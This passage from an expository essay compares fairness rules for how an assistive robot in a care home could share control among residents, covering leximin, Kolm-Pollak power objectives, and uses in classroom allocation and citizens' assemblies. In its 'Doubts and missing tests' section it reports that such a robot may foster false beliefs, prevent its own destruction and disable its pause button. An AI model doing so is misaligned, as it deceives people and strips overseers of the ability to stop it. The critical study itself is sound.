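A second response keeps the numbers but puts each person on their own scale. It comes from machine learning, where one prediction model often has to serve several groups. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, score a model by how much of each group's possible improvement it achieves, and then make the lowest score as high as possible. In terms of control, person *i* has a baseline *bᵢ* and a best attainable level *mᵢ*, and the score of policy π is

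$$\rho_i(\pi) = \frac{c_i(\pi) - b_i}{m_i - b_i}.$$

In their main example, Han and colleagues predict the incomes of workers in North Dakota from their ages. Using age improved predictions about ten times as much for non-white workers as for white workers. A standard method, which minimizes the largest gap between a group's result and its best possible result, achieved 82% of the possible improvement for non-white workers but made predictions for white workers worse than the baseline, with a score of −74%. Maximin on relative improvement achieved 57% of the possible improvement for each group. For two groups, this is the solution that Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed for bargaining problems in 1975. For more than two, Han and colleagues use its leximin version.

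Multiplying one person's scale by a constant, or adding a constant to it, leaves the score unchanged. The more detailed map of Ines's rooms would therefore make no difference, as long as it added 1 bit to her baseline, her best level and every level between. The method also stops one person from taking up all the help. In the example where the robot has six hours to divide, and each hour adds 1 bit for Omar or Ruth but a tenth of a bit for Ines, the method gives each person two hours. It would do the same if an hour with Ines added only a millionth of a bit. Some will consider that fair, and others will think her two hours are wasted.

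The designer has to supply a baseline, and the result can depend on it. The best attainable levels in the care home are 4 bits for Ines, 4 for Omar and 5 for Ruth. The baseline here is the control each person would have with the robot switched off. The table compares a version where Omar would have no control without the robot with one where he could reach four places on his own with a walking frame.

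| Baseline in bits | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 2 | 50%, 50%, 0% | 50%, 50%, 100% | 25%, 100%, 100% | 100%, 25%, −33% | 2 |
| 0, 2, 2 | 50%, 0%, 0% | 50%, 0%, 100% | 25%, 100%, 100% | 100%, −50%, −33% | 3 |

With the walking frame, Omar gains nothing from policy 2, so he has the lowest score and policy 3 wins. The residents' levels under the four policies haven't changed. Being more capable without the robot has strengthened his claim to its help, which is an odd result for a rule meant to protect people with little control.

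Measuring control against each person's best attainable level is also a problem, because that level depends on options the robot will never use. Suppose we keep the first baseline and add a fifth policy that gives Omar 10 bits and the others none. The robot won't choose it, but Omar's 2 bits under policy 2 are now only 20% of his best, while the lowest score under policy 3 is still Ines's 25%. The robot therefore switches to policy 3, and Ines loses one bit because of an option it never uses. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their rule gives up both independence of irrelevant alternatives and strong monotonicity, the principle that extra options should never make anyone worse off.

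Using the scores also means that leximin's choice can depend on the units. If Omar's baseline is 1.5 bits and the others' are 0 and 2 bits, measuring control in bits leads to policy 3, while counting outcomes leads to policy 2. Stretching or shifting one person's scale doesn't affect the result, but a nonlinear change to everyone's scale now can.

Finally, dividing by a small attainable gain magnifies errors. If the robot could raise Ines's level by at most 0.1 bits, an error of 0.05 bits in that level changes her score by 50 percentage points. Han and colleagues prove a bound on their method's error that is inversely proportional to the smallest attainable gain of any group. If a resident can't gain anything, for example because they are unconscious, the score requires dividing by zero, so the robot would have to leave them out of the comparison.

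## An objective for human power that softens leximin

Most of leximin's trouble comes from giving the worst-off person absolute priority. Heitzig and Potham propose an objective that gives people with little control a large but finite amount of extra weight, set by a single number, ξ. They intend a robot to pursue this objective all the time, but it could also serve as a fallback rule when the floors cannot all be met.

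### From one goal to a person's power

The robot starts with a list of goals that a person might have. Each goal is a set of states of the world in which the person would have what they wanted. The robot also needs a model of how the person would act if they had each goal. From this it calculates the person's capability *C* to attain goal *g* from state *s*:

$$C_g(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } g \text{ is attained in } s,\\ \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\,C_g(s')\,] & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

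where *s′* is the next state and γ, slightly below 1, is a discount for each step of delay. If everything ends before the person attains the goal, *C* is 0. Suppose Ruth wants to be in the garden, which is three minutes away, the door will be open with 90% probability, and γ is 0.99 per minute. Her capability for that goal is 0.99³ × 0.9, or about 0.87. Heitzig and Potham's axioms narrow down the form of *C* without fixing it, and they describe the final choice as pragmatic.

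A person's power *I* is then log₂ Σ *C*^ζ, the goal-attainment measure that differed from empowerment on who was worst off. With ζ = 2, Ruth's garden counts as 0.76 of a goal. Two certain goals give 1 bit, while four goals with an even chance each give 0 bits. The logarithm makes power over independent parts of life additive, so if Ruth can choose among 4 meals and, separately, among 8 films, she has 2 + 3 = 5 bits.

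Heitzig and Potham favor ζ = 2 partly for its symmetry. Someone who can bring about any of four outcomes has 2 bits. With ζ = 2, someone who gets one of the four at random, whatever they do, has −2 bits (leaving aside goals already attained). From here on, we can treat the levels in the care home's table as values of *I*.

### Adding people together

The aggregate for a group of people is

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_i 2^{-\xi I_i}, \qquad \xi > 0.$$

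Each person contributes a term that shrinks as their power grows, and the robot tries to minimize the sum. When ξ is 1, a person with 1 bit of power contributes 1/2, one with 2 bits contributes 1/4, and one with 5 bits contributes 1/32. A tiny gain for someone at 2 bits therefore counts eight times as much as the same gain for someone at 5 bits. The sum is 17/32 for policy 2 and 19/32 for policy 3, so the robot chooses policy 2.

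Economists know this kind of formula as Kolm or Kolm-Pollak welfare. Pardeshi, Foubert and Singh (2026), in *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation*, use it in an algorithm that learns how to distribute scarce resources, such as health workers' visits to patients. Their version averages the terms and rescales the result, which makes it easier to read. In bits, it is

$$K = -\frac{1}{\xi}\log_2\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i 2^{-\xi I_i}\right),$$

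the level that would be exactly as good if all *n* people had it. For a fixed group of people, *K* and *P* rank policies identically.

| ξ | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 (plain average) | 2 | 3 | 3.33 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.70 | 2.81 | 1.70 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.50 | 2.34 | 1.50 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.29 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.15 | 1.40 | 1.15 | 2 |

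Pardeshi and colleagues also prove that small errors in people's levels cause only small errors in this score. If every level is accurate to within 0.08 bits, so is the score. At ξ = 1, errors of that size could not reverse the choice between policies 2 and 3, whose scores differ by 0.16.

### The axioms behind the formula

Heitzig and Potham derive the aggregate from a list of axioms. It must depend only on people's levels of power and not on who has which level, change continuously with those levels, and rise whenever anyone's power rises. It must also satisfy independence, which is the same as separability. Together, these axioms require the robot to apply some increasing function *f* to each person's power and add up the results.

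"Disempowerment focus" requires that adding a person with unlimited power leaves the aggregate unchanged, so *f* must approach zero as a person's power grows.

The "delay invariance" axiom requires the robot's ranking of its policies to stay the same when a delay affects everybody alike. For example, if a slower lift in the care home discounts every goal by the same factor, each resident's power falls by the same number of bits, and the ranking must not change. Apart from constants, only three kinds of function satisfy the axiom: a straight line, an exponential that grows without limit, and −2^(−ξ*I*), which levels off.

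Either of two further axioms in the paper excludes the first two functions, leaving only the third. Inequality aversion is a strict form of the Pigou-Dalton principle. "Limited trade-off" is the condition that, when two people are equally powerful, there is some loss to one that no gain to the other can offset.

Disempowerment focus seems to be enough without them, though. Linear and growing exponential functions have no upper limit, so an all-powerful newcomer's term would outweigh everyone else's. A designer who wants a large enough gain for one person to justify any loss to another must therefore also reject disempowerment focus.

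The last axiom, that a person's power adds up across independent areas of life, requires taking the logarithm of the sum. This does not affect which policy ranks highest.

Heitzig and Potham (2025) had already used the same sum in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, but they chose its form for properties they wanted. They set ξ to 1 so that a robot would not take away one person's last binary choice to benefit one other person. The 2026 paper derives the form and leaves ξ open, which allows values too low to provide that protection. The earlier paper's list of expected behaviors included not disempowering humans "by definition", but the 2026 list omits this item.

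### The value of ξ at which the choice changes

Ruth has 5 bits under both policies 2 and 3, so her term cancels. If we write *x* for 2^(−ξ), policy 2 is better when

$$2x^2 < x + x^4.$$

Dividing by *x* and moving everything to one side gives *x*³ − 2*x* + 1 > 0, which factors as

$$(x-1)(x^2+x-1) > 0.$$

Since ξ is positive, *x* is below 1 and the first factor is negative. The second must therefore be negative too, which means that *x* is below (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. Converting back, policy 2 wins when

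$$\xi > \log_2\frac{1+\sqrt5}{2} \approx 0.694,$$

and policy 3 wins when ξ is lower. The ranking at ξ = 1 is 2, 3, 1, 4, which still differs from leximin's. Policy 1 overtakes policy 3 at about ξ = 1.50, and above that value the robot ranks all four policies as leximin does.

Something similar happens with any finite menu. Suppose we sort two lists from lowest to highest and they first differ at some position, where one is higher by *d* bits. Earlier terms cancel. If *m* people remain, counting from that position, the list that is higher there has a smaller sum whenever 2^(ξ*d*) is greater than *m*, or

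$$\xi > \frac{\log_2 m}{d}.$$

Any ξ above 1.585 therefore reproduces leximin when there are three residents and their levels are whole numbers of bits. *Fair Influence Maximization* (2020), a paper on spreading information fairly through social networks, proves the equivalent result for sums of powers. The aggregate becomes such a sum if we count outcomes instead of bits.

No single ξ works for every possible menu, because the gap *d* can be as small as we like. That is an advantage when the gap is trivial. In the hallway rug example, leximin shut the garden door because of a difference of a thousandth of a bit, but this objective keeps the door open unless ξ is above 1,000.

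### What one person can lose

Heitzig and Potham state the protection their objective provides in Corollary 4.1. If *k* is at most 2^ξ − 1, no increase for *k* other people who start at 1 bit each, however large, can make up for reducing one person from 1 bit to 0.

To see why, start with *k* + 1 people who have 1 bit each. Their terms add up to (*k* + 1) × 2^(−ξ), which is at most 1 if *k* + 1 is at most 2^ξ. If one person falls to 0 bits, that person's term becomes 1. The others' terms stay above zero however powerful they become, so the new sum is more than 1. The change therefore makes things worse whenever *k* + 1 is at most 2^ξ.

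The table also shows how many residents would have to gain as much as Omar, from 2 bits to 4, before policy 3 won.

| ξ | Largest *k* that can never justify the loss | Smallest *k* that can | Residents like Omar needed for policy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 8 | 8 |

The protection ends abruptly, because once there is one person too many, each of them only has to rise above 2 bits. At ξ = 1, two people who go from two options to five can justify taking away a third person's only choice. If ξ is below 1, the corollary doesn't protect anyone against even one other person.

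In *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion*, Fleurbaey and Zambrano (2024) ask a more general question about income. If Ana and Ben start out equal, how much may we take from Ana to make Ben as rich as we like? Under the Kolm-Pollak formula, the limit is the same at every starting level, and in this objective it is 1/ξ bits. Ana could lose up to 1 bit, or half her options, at ξ = 1, and up to half a bit, or about 29% of them, at ξ = 2.

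If Ana starts with less than that constant amount, she can lose everything. Suppose ξ is 1 and two people have 0.9 bits each. Raising one of them above 3.8 bits would justify leaving the other with none. Fleurbaey and Zambrano consider this a serious disadvantage of the formula and propose an alternative that protects a larger fraction of a person's holdings when that person has less. A designer could try the same with bits, but would have to give up delay invariance, because that axiom forces the maximum loss to be the same number of bits for everyone who starts with more than that number.

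With *k* others, the maximum loss grows to log₂(*k* + 1)/ξ bits. If everyone has 4 bits and ξ is 1, only the gains of sixteen or more people can justify reducing somebody to 0. An AI system with a million users needs a ξ of about 20 to keep the others' gains from outweighing one user's last bit.

Surveys give a rough idea of which values of ξ people might accept. Fleurbaey and Zambrano cite two, which found an average inequality aversion of 2.9 among students and 3.27 in Ontario. Their coefficient equals ξ + 1 if we treat options like dollars, so ξ would be about 1.9 to 2.3, which favors policy 2. But those surveys asked about income, and people may not value an extra option the way they value an extra dollar.

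### Levelling down, large numbers and the worse map

The aggregate rises whenever anyone's power rises, so policy 2 beats policy 1 at every ξ. Shutting the garden door is never an improvement if it benefits nobody. But gains for people who already have a lot of power count for very little. Taking Ruth from 5 bits to 6 lowers the sum by only 1/64 when ξ is 1.

The table shows that large numbers of people can outweigh Ines. This can happen even when each person gains very little. At ξ = 1, taking her from 2 bits to 1 is justified if it gives 1,159 people at 5 bits a hundredth of a bit each. At ξ = 2, it takes nearly 14,000 people. A designer who finds this unacceptable can raise ξ, but then the robot starts to spend more of its time on Ines again. The next table applies the objective to the earlier example with six hours, where each hour gives Ines a tenth of a bit or one of the others a whole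 bit.

| ξ | Hours for Ines | Hours for the other two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 and 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 and 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 and 0 |

Once ξ reaches 4, the robot divides its time exactly as leximin would, though unlike leximin it still wouldn't spend an hour giving Ines a millionth of a bit. But protecting one user against a million others takes a ξ of 20, far above the value at which Ines took up the whole day. Because the same parameter controls both problems, the designer has to decide which one to tolerate.

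Choosing a different ξ cannot correct an error in how power is measured. If the more detailed map of Ines's rooms adds a bit to her measured power under every policy, comparing policies 2 and 3 comes down to 2^(−3ξ) against 2^(−4ξ), and policy 3 wins at every ξ. Raising ξ magnifies the error, because one false bit halves a person's term at ξ = 1 but divides it by eight at ξ = 3.

Heitzig and Potham recognize that the list of goals can distort the result, for instance by splitting some goals into many more variations than others. In an appendix, they suggest making every possible state a goal, so that nobody has to draw up a list. The result would then depend on how finely the robot's model divides the world into states, as it did with the map.

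### No floor in the formula

The aggregate doesn't use the floors. Under policy 3, Omar reaches the 4 bits that the home promised him, but the robot counts his fourth bit the same as if nobody had promised it. A floor is a fixed level, so a ranking that treats it as special can change when everyone loses the same number of bits, which the delay invariance axiom forbids. The anonymity axiom also rules out giving different people different floors.

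Using the aggregate as a constraint, as Heitzig and Potham suggest, would not restore individual floors either. If the residents start at (2, 2, 2) and ξ is 1, moving to (1, 4, 5) raises the aggregate, so a rule that the aggregate must never fall would let the robot halve Ines's options.

A designer could instead measure each person's power relative to their floor, replacing *I* with *I* − *f*. This changes nothing if all the floors are equal. With floors of 2 bits for Ines and 4 for the others, and ξ = 1, the sums are 5.5 for policy 2 and 3.5 for policy 3, so the robot would choose policy 3, as it would under leximin on shortfalls with the same floors.

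### Unequal shares and taking turns

The robot usually divides resources equally. If an amount *m* of a resource gives a person *f*(*m*) bits of power, an equal split is best when *f* is linear or has diminishing returns, and even when returns increase moderately. The robot chooses an unequal split only if returns increase so steeply that 2^(−ξ*f*(*m*)) is no longer convex.

Suppose a robot has forty minutes to get ten residents out of bed, and four minutes each is too little to help anyone. A resident has 2 bits of power in a wheelchair and 0 bits in bed. At ξ = 1, spending four minutes on each resident gives a sum of 10, while fully helping eight gives 2 + 8/4 = 4. A lower sum is better, so the robot helps the eight, whereas maximin would be indifferent.

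The treatment of time is less reassuring. Heitzig and Potham first calculate *P* for each moment and then combine the moments into long-term power:

$$L = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\!\left[\Big(\sum_u \gamma_r^{\,u}\, 2^{-\eta P_u}\Big)^{\rho}\right].$$

Here *u* counts steps into the future, γᵣ discounts later steps, η penalizes unevenness over time, and ρ penalizes uncertainty. *P* does not depend on which resident has which level. *L* is therefore the same whether one resident has 1 bit every day and another has 4, or the two swap levels each day, so the robot has no reason to let them take turns.

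An alternative in the appendix first summarizes each person's future and then combines people. For two residents over two days, with ξ = 2, η and ρ at 1 and no discounting, the sum is 1.02 if the same person always has 1 bit and 0.63 if they alternate. A smaller sum is better, so the robot would have them alternate. Heitzig and Potham chose to combine people first, mainly for practical reasons such as comparing power between generations. For a care home where the same few people need help every afternoon, summarizing each person's future first looks better.

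### Maximizing only softly

The robot chooses its policy at random, with higher-scoring policies more likely, and a parameter βᵣ sets how strongly it favors them. In the abstract of a GSAI Seminar (2025) talk, part of a series on guaranteed safe AI, Heitzig explained that an agent that fully maximized the metric would be "guaranteed" not to disempower humanity, but only relative to its model of the world and to this definition of power. Both could be wrong, so Heitzig and Potham prefer that the agent not fully maximize the metric.

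The care home example shows the drawback. If the robot makes one choice for the whole afternoon and ξ, η and ρ are all 1, it selects each policy with probability proportional to 2^(βᵣ*P*).

| βᵣ | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 32% | 29% | 16% |
| 5 | 10% | 56% | 32% | 2% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 90% | 10% | Almost 0% |

At βᵣ = 5, the robot shuts Ruth indoors for no reason on one afternoon in ten and locks the ward about once every two months. So an objective that rejects levelling down can still produce a robot that levels down. One remedy would be to remove every policy that is worse than some other policy for at least one person and better for nobody, then randomize among the rest. This would exclude policy 1 but not policy 4, because policy 4 is the only one that gives Ines 4 bits.

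### Doubts and missing tests

Heitzig and Potham admit that some of their axioms may seem extreme, especially in how much inequality aversion they require. They defend this by appealing to minimal individual rights, the idea that everyone should have some choices that nobody else's gains can override. The corollary supports that idea only for small groups, since *k* is limited.

They also expect some behavior that a care home might not want. The robot may encourage false beliefs about what other people will do if those beliefs help people attain their goals. It will probably prevent people from destroying it, because that would permanently deprive them of its help, and it may even disable its pause button if it thinks people depend on it heavily. They also warn that training could produce a convenient but inaccurate model of the world, which would make the robot's estimates wishful thinking.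 They call for independent attempts to break the approach and for tests with real people in large, safety-critical settings.

No one has yet run such tests. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham trained a robot in a small grid world where a locked door separated a simulated person from their goal. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, although it was not told what the goal was. But there was only one simulated person, so the experiment could not show how the robot would divide control between people. The 2026 paper contains no new experiment and leaves empirical tests to a companion paper.

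*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* reports a study in which 18 participants preferred an assistant trained to increase its user's empowerment, a related measure, to a strong alternative 78% of the time. Each assistant served one user, so it never had to choose between people like Ines and Omar.

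## Computing leximin, and two systems that use it

The care home has only four policies, so we can rank them by sorting their lists. A robot that faces twenty yes-or-no decisions in an afternoon has more than a million policies and needs a faster method. Computer scientists have one, but it usually produces a lottery over policies instead of a single policy. In the care home, whichever policy the lottery picks leaves somebody with 1 bit.

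### Maximize, fix and repeat

The standard method relies on linear programming, a technique for making one weighted sum as large as possible while keeping others within limits. Let *x*_π be the probability that the robot draws policy π. Person *i*'s expected control is the average of their levels under all the policies, weighted by these probabilities. The first step is to

$$\text{maximize } M \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_\pi x_\pi\, c_i(\pi) \ge M \text{ for every } i, \qquad \sum_\pi x_\pi = 1, \qquad x_\pi \ge 0.$$

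The resulting *M* is the highest expected level that a lottery can guarantee to everyone. The algorithm then finds the people who cannot rise above *M* without pushing somebody else below it, and fixes their levels at *M*. Next it maximizes the lowest level among the remaining people, and repeats the process until it has fixed everyone's level.

The algorithm must fix only people who cannot rise above *M* under any best lottery, because a person who is at *M* under one may be higher under another. It can check this by solving one more linear program for each person. At least one person is always stuck at *M*. If each person could rise above *M* under some best lottery, mixing those lotteries in equal parts would lift everyone above *M*, so *M* would not have been the maximum.

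In the care home, Ines and Omar have 4 bits between them under policies 1 and 2, and 5 bits between them under policies 3 and 4. No lottery can therefore give both of them more than 2.5 bits. Only one lottery gives them exactly that, which is to draw policy 3 or policy 4 with equal chance:

$$\tfrac12\,(1,\,4,\,5) + \tfrac12\,(4,\,1,\,1) = (2.5,\;2.5,\;3).$$

The first step fixes Ines and Omar at 2.5 bits. No other lottery achieves this, so Ruth has to stay at 3 and the algorithm stops.

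Balan, Richards and Luke (2008), in *Algorithms for Leximin-Optimal Fair Policies in Repeated Games*, worked out a version of the method for a decision-maker who faces the same choice repeatedly, such as a department head who assigns classes to professors every semester. They wrote the paper for a conference but shelved it after finding that other researchers had already published the algorithms. They treat a lottery as a long-run average. In one of their examples, two players can get 1 point each in every round, or one of them can get 100 while the other gets nothing. Taking turns at the 100 points gives each player an average of 50.

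### Why the algorithms use lotteries

One reason for using lotteries is fairness, as when Frankfurt's ten people draw lots for eight places.

The other reason is that the algorithm depends on mixing policies. Suppose two people face only the policies (1, 2) and (2, 1), and the robot has to pick one outright. The best lowest level is 1, but neither person is limited to 1, since each has 2 under one of the policies, so the algorithm has nobody whose level it can fix. If the robot can use lotteries, the algorithm gives both people 1.5 and stops.

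Choosing a single option can also be much harder to compute than choosing a lottery. *Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization* (Hartman, Aumann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of sharing out indivisible goods among people who each value a bundle at the sum of their values for its items. Maximizing the total value is easy, because each item can go to whoever values it most. Finding a single allocation that makes the lowest value as high as possible is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case. Finding a lottery that makes the lowest expected value as high as possible is easy.

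### Fair prospects and fair results

Leximin over single policies selects policy 2, while leximin over lotteries selects the coin toss between policies 3 and 4.

| | Expected control (Ines, Omar, Ruth) | Lowest level after the draw | Chance of reaching 4 bits (Ines, Omar, Ruth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 2 | 2, 2, 5 | 2 bits | 0%, 0%, 100% |
| Coin toss | 2.5, 2.5, 3 | 1 bit | 50%, 50%, 50% |

The coin toss makes people's prospects fairer, since Ines and Omar can each expect more than 2 bits before the coin is tossed, but Policy 2 has the fairer result because nobody ends up with less than 2 bits.

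The home's reason for setting a floor determines which of these the floor is meant to protect. If anything below 4 bits is nearly useless, the coin toss is better, because it gives Ines and Omar each an even chance of a good afternoon, while policy 2 gives them none. The coin toss is also the best lottery if the robot applies leximin to people's chances of reaching their floors. If 1 bit is intolerable and 2 bits are only inconvenient, policy 2 is better.

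The second reading fits the care home better, since its floors apply to every afternoon. A fair draw at lunchtime is little comfort to someone who then spends five hours stuck in a chair. Even if the draw is repeated every day, there is a 9% chance that Ines will have ten or more afternoons with 1 bit in a fortnight. Alternating between the two policies would at least avoid this.

With lotteries, leximin's choice depends on the size of people's levels as well as their order, because the levels are averaged. If the robot replaced each level *c* with −1/*c* before averaging, Ines and Omar would each score −0.5 under policy 2 and −0.625 under the coin toss, so the same algorithm would choose policy 2. A designer who dislikes the gamble can therefore keep the algorithm and change the scale, but has to decide how much worse 1 bit is than 2.

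Another option is to compare results first and use lotteries only to break ties. If the available policies were (1, 4, 5) and (4, 1, 5), leximin over single policies would rank them equally, and a robot that always took the first would leave Ines with 1 bit every day. Tossing a coin each day would share the bad afternoons between Ines and Omar without making any result worse. In the original care home, this approach selects policy 2, because no other policy ties with it for first place. But the robot has to solve the harder problem first.

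### Using a solver for totals

Many planning programs find the option with the largest total benefit. Hartman and colleagues prove that any such program can be used to compute a leximin lottery if it can also handle weighted totals, in which some people's benefits count more than others'.

The program doesn't need lotteries, because a lottery's total is an average of its options' totals and so can't exceed the highest of them. The lottery comes from running the program with different weights to get several options, then mixing them.

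In a simplified version for the care home, the robot begins with equal weights, and the program returns policy 3, which has the largest total. Ines has the least under policy 3, so the robot puts all the weight on her, and the program returns policy 4. The best mixture of policies 3 and 4 gives Ines and Omar 2.5 bits each. To check whether any other policy could improve on this, the robot gives Ines and Omar a weight of ½ each and Ruth none. The weighted totals for the four policies are then 2, 2, 2.5 and 2.5. No policy scores above 2.5, so no lottery can either, and 2.5 bits is the highest that the lowest level can be.

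The full proof covers problems with astronomically many options. Hartman and colleagues write each round of the algorithm as a linear program with one variable for every option, then switch to its dual, a companion program in which each option becomes a constraint. Each constraint requires a weighted total to be at most 1, so if any option breaks this limit, the one with the largest total does. The program for totals can find that option without checking all the others. The finished lottery mixes only a manageable number of options.

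The result also holds for approximate programs. If a program always finds an option worth at least 90% of the best weighted total, the method produces a 90% approximation of the leximin lottery. For example, if the leximin lottery gives (2.5, 2.5, 3), the method's lottery is at least as good, by leximin's ranking, as (2.25, 2.25, 2.7).

This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because leximin ranks two lists only by the first position where they differ. If the best lottery gave three people (1, 10, 10), a 90% approximation must rank at least as high as (0.9, 9, 9). A lottery giving everyone 0.91 would qualify, although two people would get less than a tenth of what the best lottery gave them. Hartman and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier definition of approximation was stronger, and leave open whether their method can satisfy it.

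In AIhub's *Interview with Eden Hartman* (2025), Hartman says the result challenges the common view that fairness must always reduce efficiency. But the theorem is about how hard the computation is, not how much people end up with. In the care home, the coin toss has an expected total of 8 bits, compared with 9 for policy 2 and 10 for policy 3.

Two of the theorem's conditions matter for control. First, benefits must not be negative. Empowerment never is, but Heitzig and Potham's power measure can be, as when Nora had −3 bits. Second, the theorem covers only prospects. Hartman and colleagues do not know whether a program for totals would also help to find the best single option, so a designer who cares about results cannot rely on this shortcut.

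### Classrooms for charter schools

In May 2014, an official from a large California school district asked researchers for help deciding which charter schools would get the district's unused classrooms. Charter schools are publicly funded but run independently, and state law requires districts to share their buildings fairly with them. In *Leximin Allocations in the Real World*, Kurokawa, Procaccia and Shah (2018) describe the system they designed.

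Each charter school states how many classrooms it needs and which buildings it would accept. Because schools had always turned down offers that split them between buildings, a school gets either all its classrooms in one acceptable building or nothing. The system equalizes the schools' chances of getting what they asked for.

Suppose building A has one free classroom and building B has two, and four schools apply:

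| School | Classrooms needed | Buildings accepted | Chance under leximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | A | 75% |
| 2 | 1 | A or B | 75% |
| 3 | 1 | B | 50% |
| 4 | 2 | B | 50% |

Schools 3 and 4 need three classrooms between them and will accept only building B, so they can never both get space. The first round of the algorithm finds that the lowest chance cannot exceed 50%, and fixes these two schools at 50%. The second round raises the other two to 75%. In half the draws, schools 1, 2 and 3 all get space. In the other half, school 4 takes building B, and schools 1 and 2 have an equal chance of getting the classroom in building A. Plain maximin would have allowed all four schools to stay at 50%.

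Maximizing the number of successful schools would put those with large requests at a disadvantage. If a building has two classrooms, three schools need one each and a fourth needs both, the fourth would never get them. Leximin gives every school a 40% chance, which lowers the expected number of successful schools from 2 to 1.6.

The loss can be far larger. Kurokawa and colleagues describe a family of cases in which many schools each need a whole building. If there are ten classrooms, ten schools that need one each, and a hundred schools that need all ten, leximin gives every school a 1 in 101 chance. On average, it satisfies about 1.1 schools, when it could have satisfied ten.

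Such cases were rare in simulations based on the district's own data. With up to 300 charter schools, leximin on average satisfied at least 98% of the maximum number of schools and filled at least 98% of the maximum number of classrooms. Kurokawa and colleagues also proved that the expected number of classrooms filled is never less than a quarter of the maximum, and conjectured that the true lower bound is half.

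These figures are averages over the lottery, and a single draw can be much worse. In another of the paper's examples, with two buildings of 10 and 100 classrooms, there is at least a one-in-six chance that only 11 of the 110 classrooms are filled. When that happens, a school that needs one room is alone in the large building, because the only other school that wants space there needs all 100 rooms.

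A version of the leximin algorithm that listed every possible combination of schools could not handle more than 15 schools. A version that searched for useful combinations as it ran solved cases with 300 schools in a little over three minutes, and the resulting lotteries mixed fewer than eight allocations on average.

The district never used the system. In January 2015, it asked charter schools to list the buildings they would accept so that it could compare the algorithm with its manual process, but in April it ended the collaboration without giving the researchers a reason. The researchers had found it difficult to persuade people to accept lotteries. The word "lottery" made the method easy to understand, but it also led to legal objections and had bad associations, even though many charter schools admit their pupils by lottery.

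### Choosing citizens' assemblies

Leximin has had more success in selecting citizens' assemblies, panels of ordinary people who meet to discuss a public question and recommend what to do. Organizers invite thousands of people at random, and usually 2% to 5% agree to take part. These volunteers are not typical of the population. They often include too many university graduates, for instance, so the organizers set quotas for characteristics such as age, gender and education, and draw a panel that meets them.

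*Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) uses leximin to make volunteers' chances of selection as equal as the quotas allow. Its smallest example has five volunteers and three seats. The panel must include one older person and two younger ones, with at least one woman and one man. Bob and Ella are the older volunteers.

| Volunteer | Chance under the earlier method | Chance under leximin |
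|---|---|---|
| Alice (young woman) | 58% | 67% |
| Bob (older man) | 67% | 50% |
| Ciara (young woman) | 58% | 67% |
| Dan (young man) | 83% | 67% |
| Ella (older woman) | 33% | 50% |

(The published example gives Dan's earlier chance as 50%, but the probabilities it lists for the panels add up to 83%.)

Every panel includes exactly one of Bob and Ella, so their chances always add up to 100%. The first round fixes them at 50% each. The second round divides the other two seats equally among the three younger volunteers. Ella's chance rises by 17 percentage points, and Bob's and Dan's each fall by 17.

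Real pools contain too many possible panels to list, so the algorithm starts with a few. It finds the fairest lottery over those, then searches for the new panel that would improve the lottery most, and repeats until no panel would improve it. This search resembles the step in Hartman and colleagues' method that looks for the largest weighted total.

Flanigan and colleagues compared leximin with the method that the Sortition Foundation, a British organization, had used before. That method picked people one by one and was meant to avoid breaking a quota later. It met the quotas but did not control each person's chance of being selected. The table shows five of the ten real pools.

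| Organizer | Volunteers | Seats | Average chance | Lowest chance, earlier method | Lowest chance, leximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sortition Foundation | 1,727 | 110 | 6.4% | at most 0.03% | 2.6% |
| Center for Climate Assemblies | 825 | 75 | 9.1% | at most 0.03% | 2.4% |
| Of By For | 321 | 30 | 9.3% | at most 0.03% | 4.7% |
| Nexus | 342 | 170 | 49.7% | at most 2.24% | 32.5% |
| MASS LBP | 70 | 24 | 34.3% | at most 14.9% | 20.0% |

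The improvement extended well beyond the few volunteers with the lowest chances. In the median pool, the earlier method had given 46% of volunteers a lower chance than the lowest leximin gave anyone. The Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, fell by 5 to 16 percentage points in nine pools and barely changed in the MASS LBP pool, where the quotas were loose.

Flanigan and colleagues argue that the people with tiny chances of selection could not have made up for them by belonging to groups that volunteer readily. In the median pool, the average chance was more than 100 times the lowest one. To even things out over the whole process, the people with the lowest chance would have to be more than 100 times as likely to volunteer as the average person, which is impossible when the average person volunteers at least 2% of the time.

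Raising some volunteers' chances of selection meant lowering others', because the chances always add up to the number of seats, as de Azevedo and Gölz (2026) point out in *Maximally Random Sortition*. By June 2021, the Sortition Foundation alone had used the leximin algorithm to select more than 40 panels. De Azevedo and Gölz report that organizers now widely use leximin and closely related methods.

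### Manipulation

Later research found that volunteers can exploit leximin by lying. The algorithm raises low chances of selection without limiting high ones, so someone who guesses which characteristics the organizers are short of, and claims to have them, may be guaranteed a seat. Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, explain that minimizing the highest chance removes most of the incentive to lie, but often leaves many honest volunteers with no chance.

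They propose a compromise called Goldilocks, which minimizes

$$\frac{\text{highest chance}}{\text{average chance}} + \gamma \cdot \frac{\text{average chance}}{\text{lowest chance}},$$

where a larger γ gives more weight to protecting people with low chances. On data from real assemblies, with γ at 1, the lowest chance was nearly as high as under leximin, and the highest chance was nearly as low as it could be.

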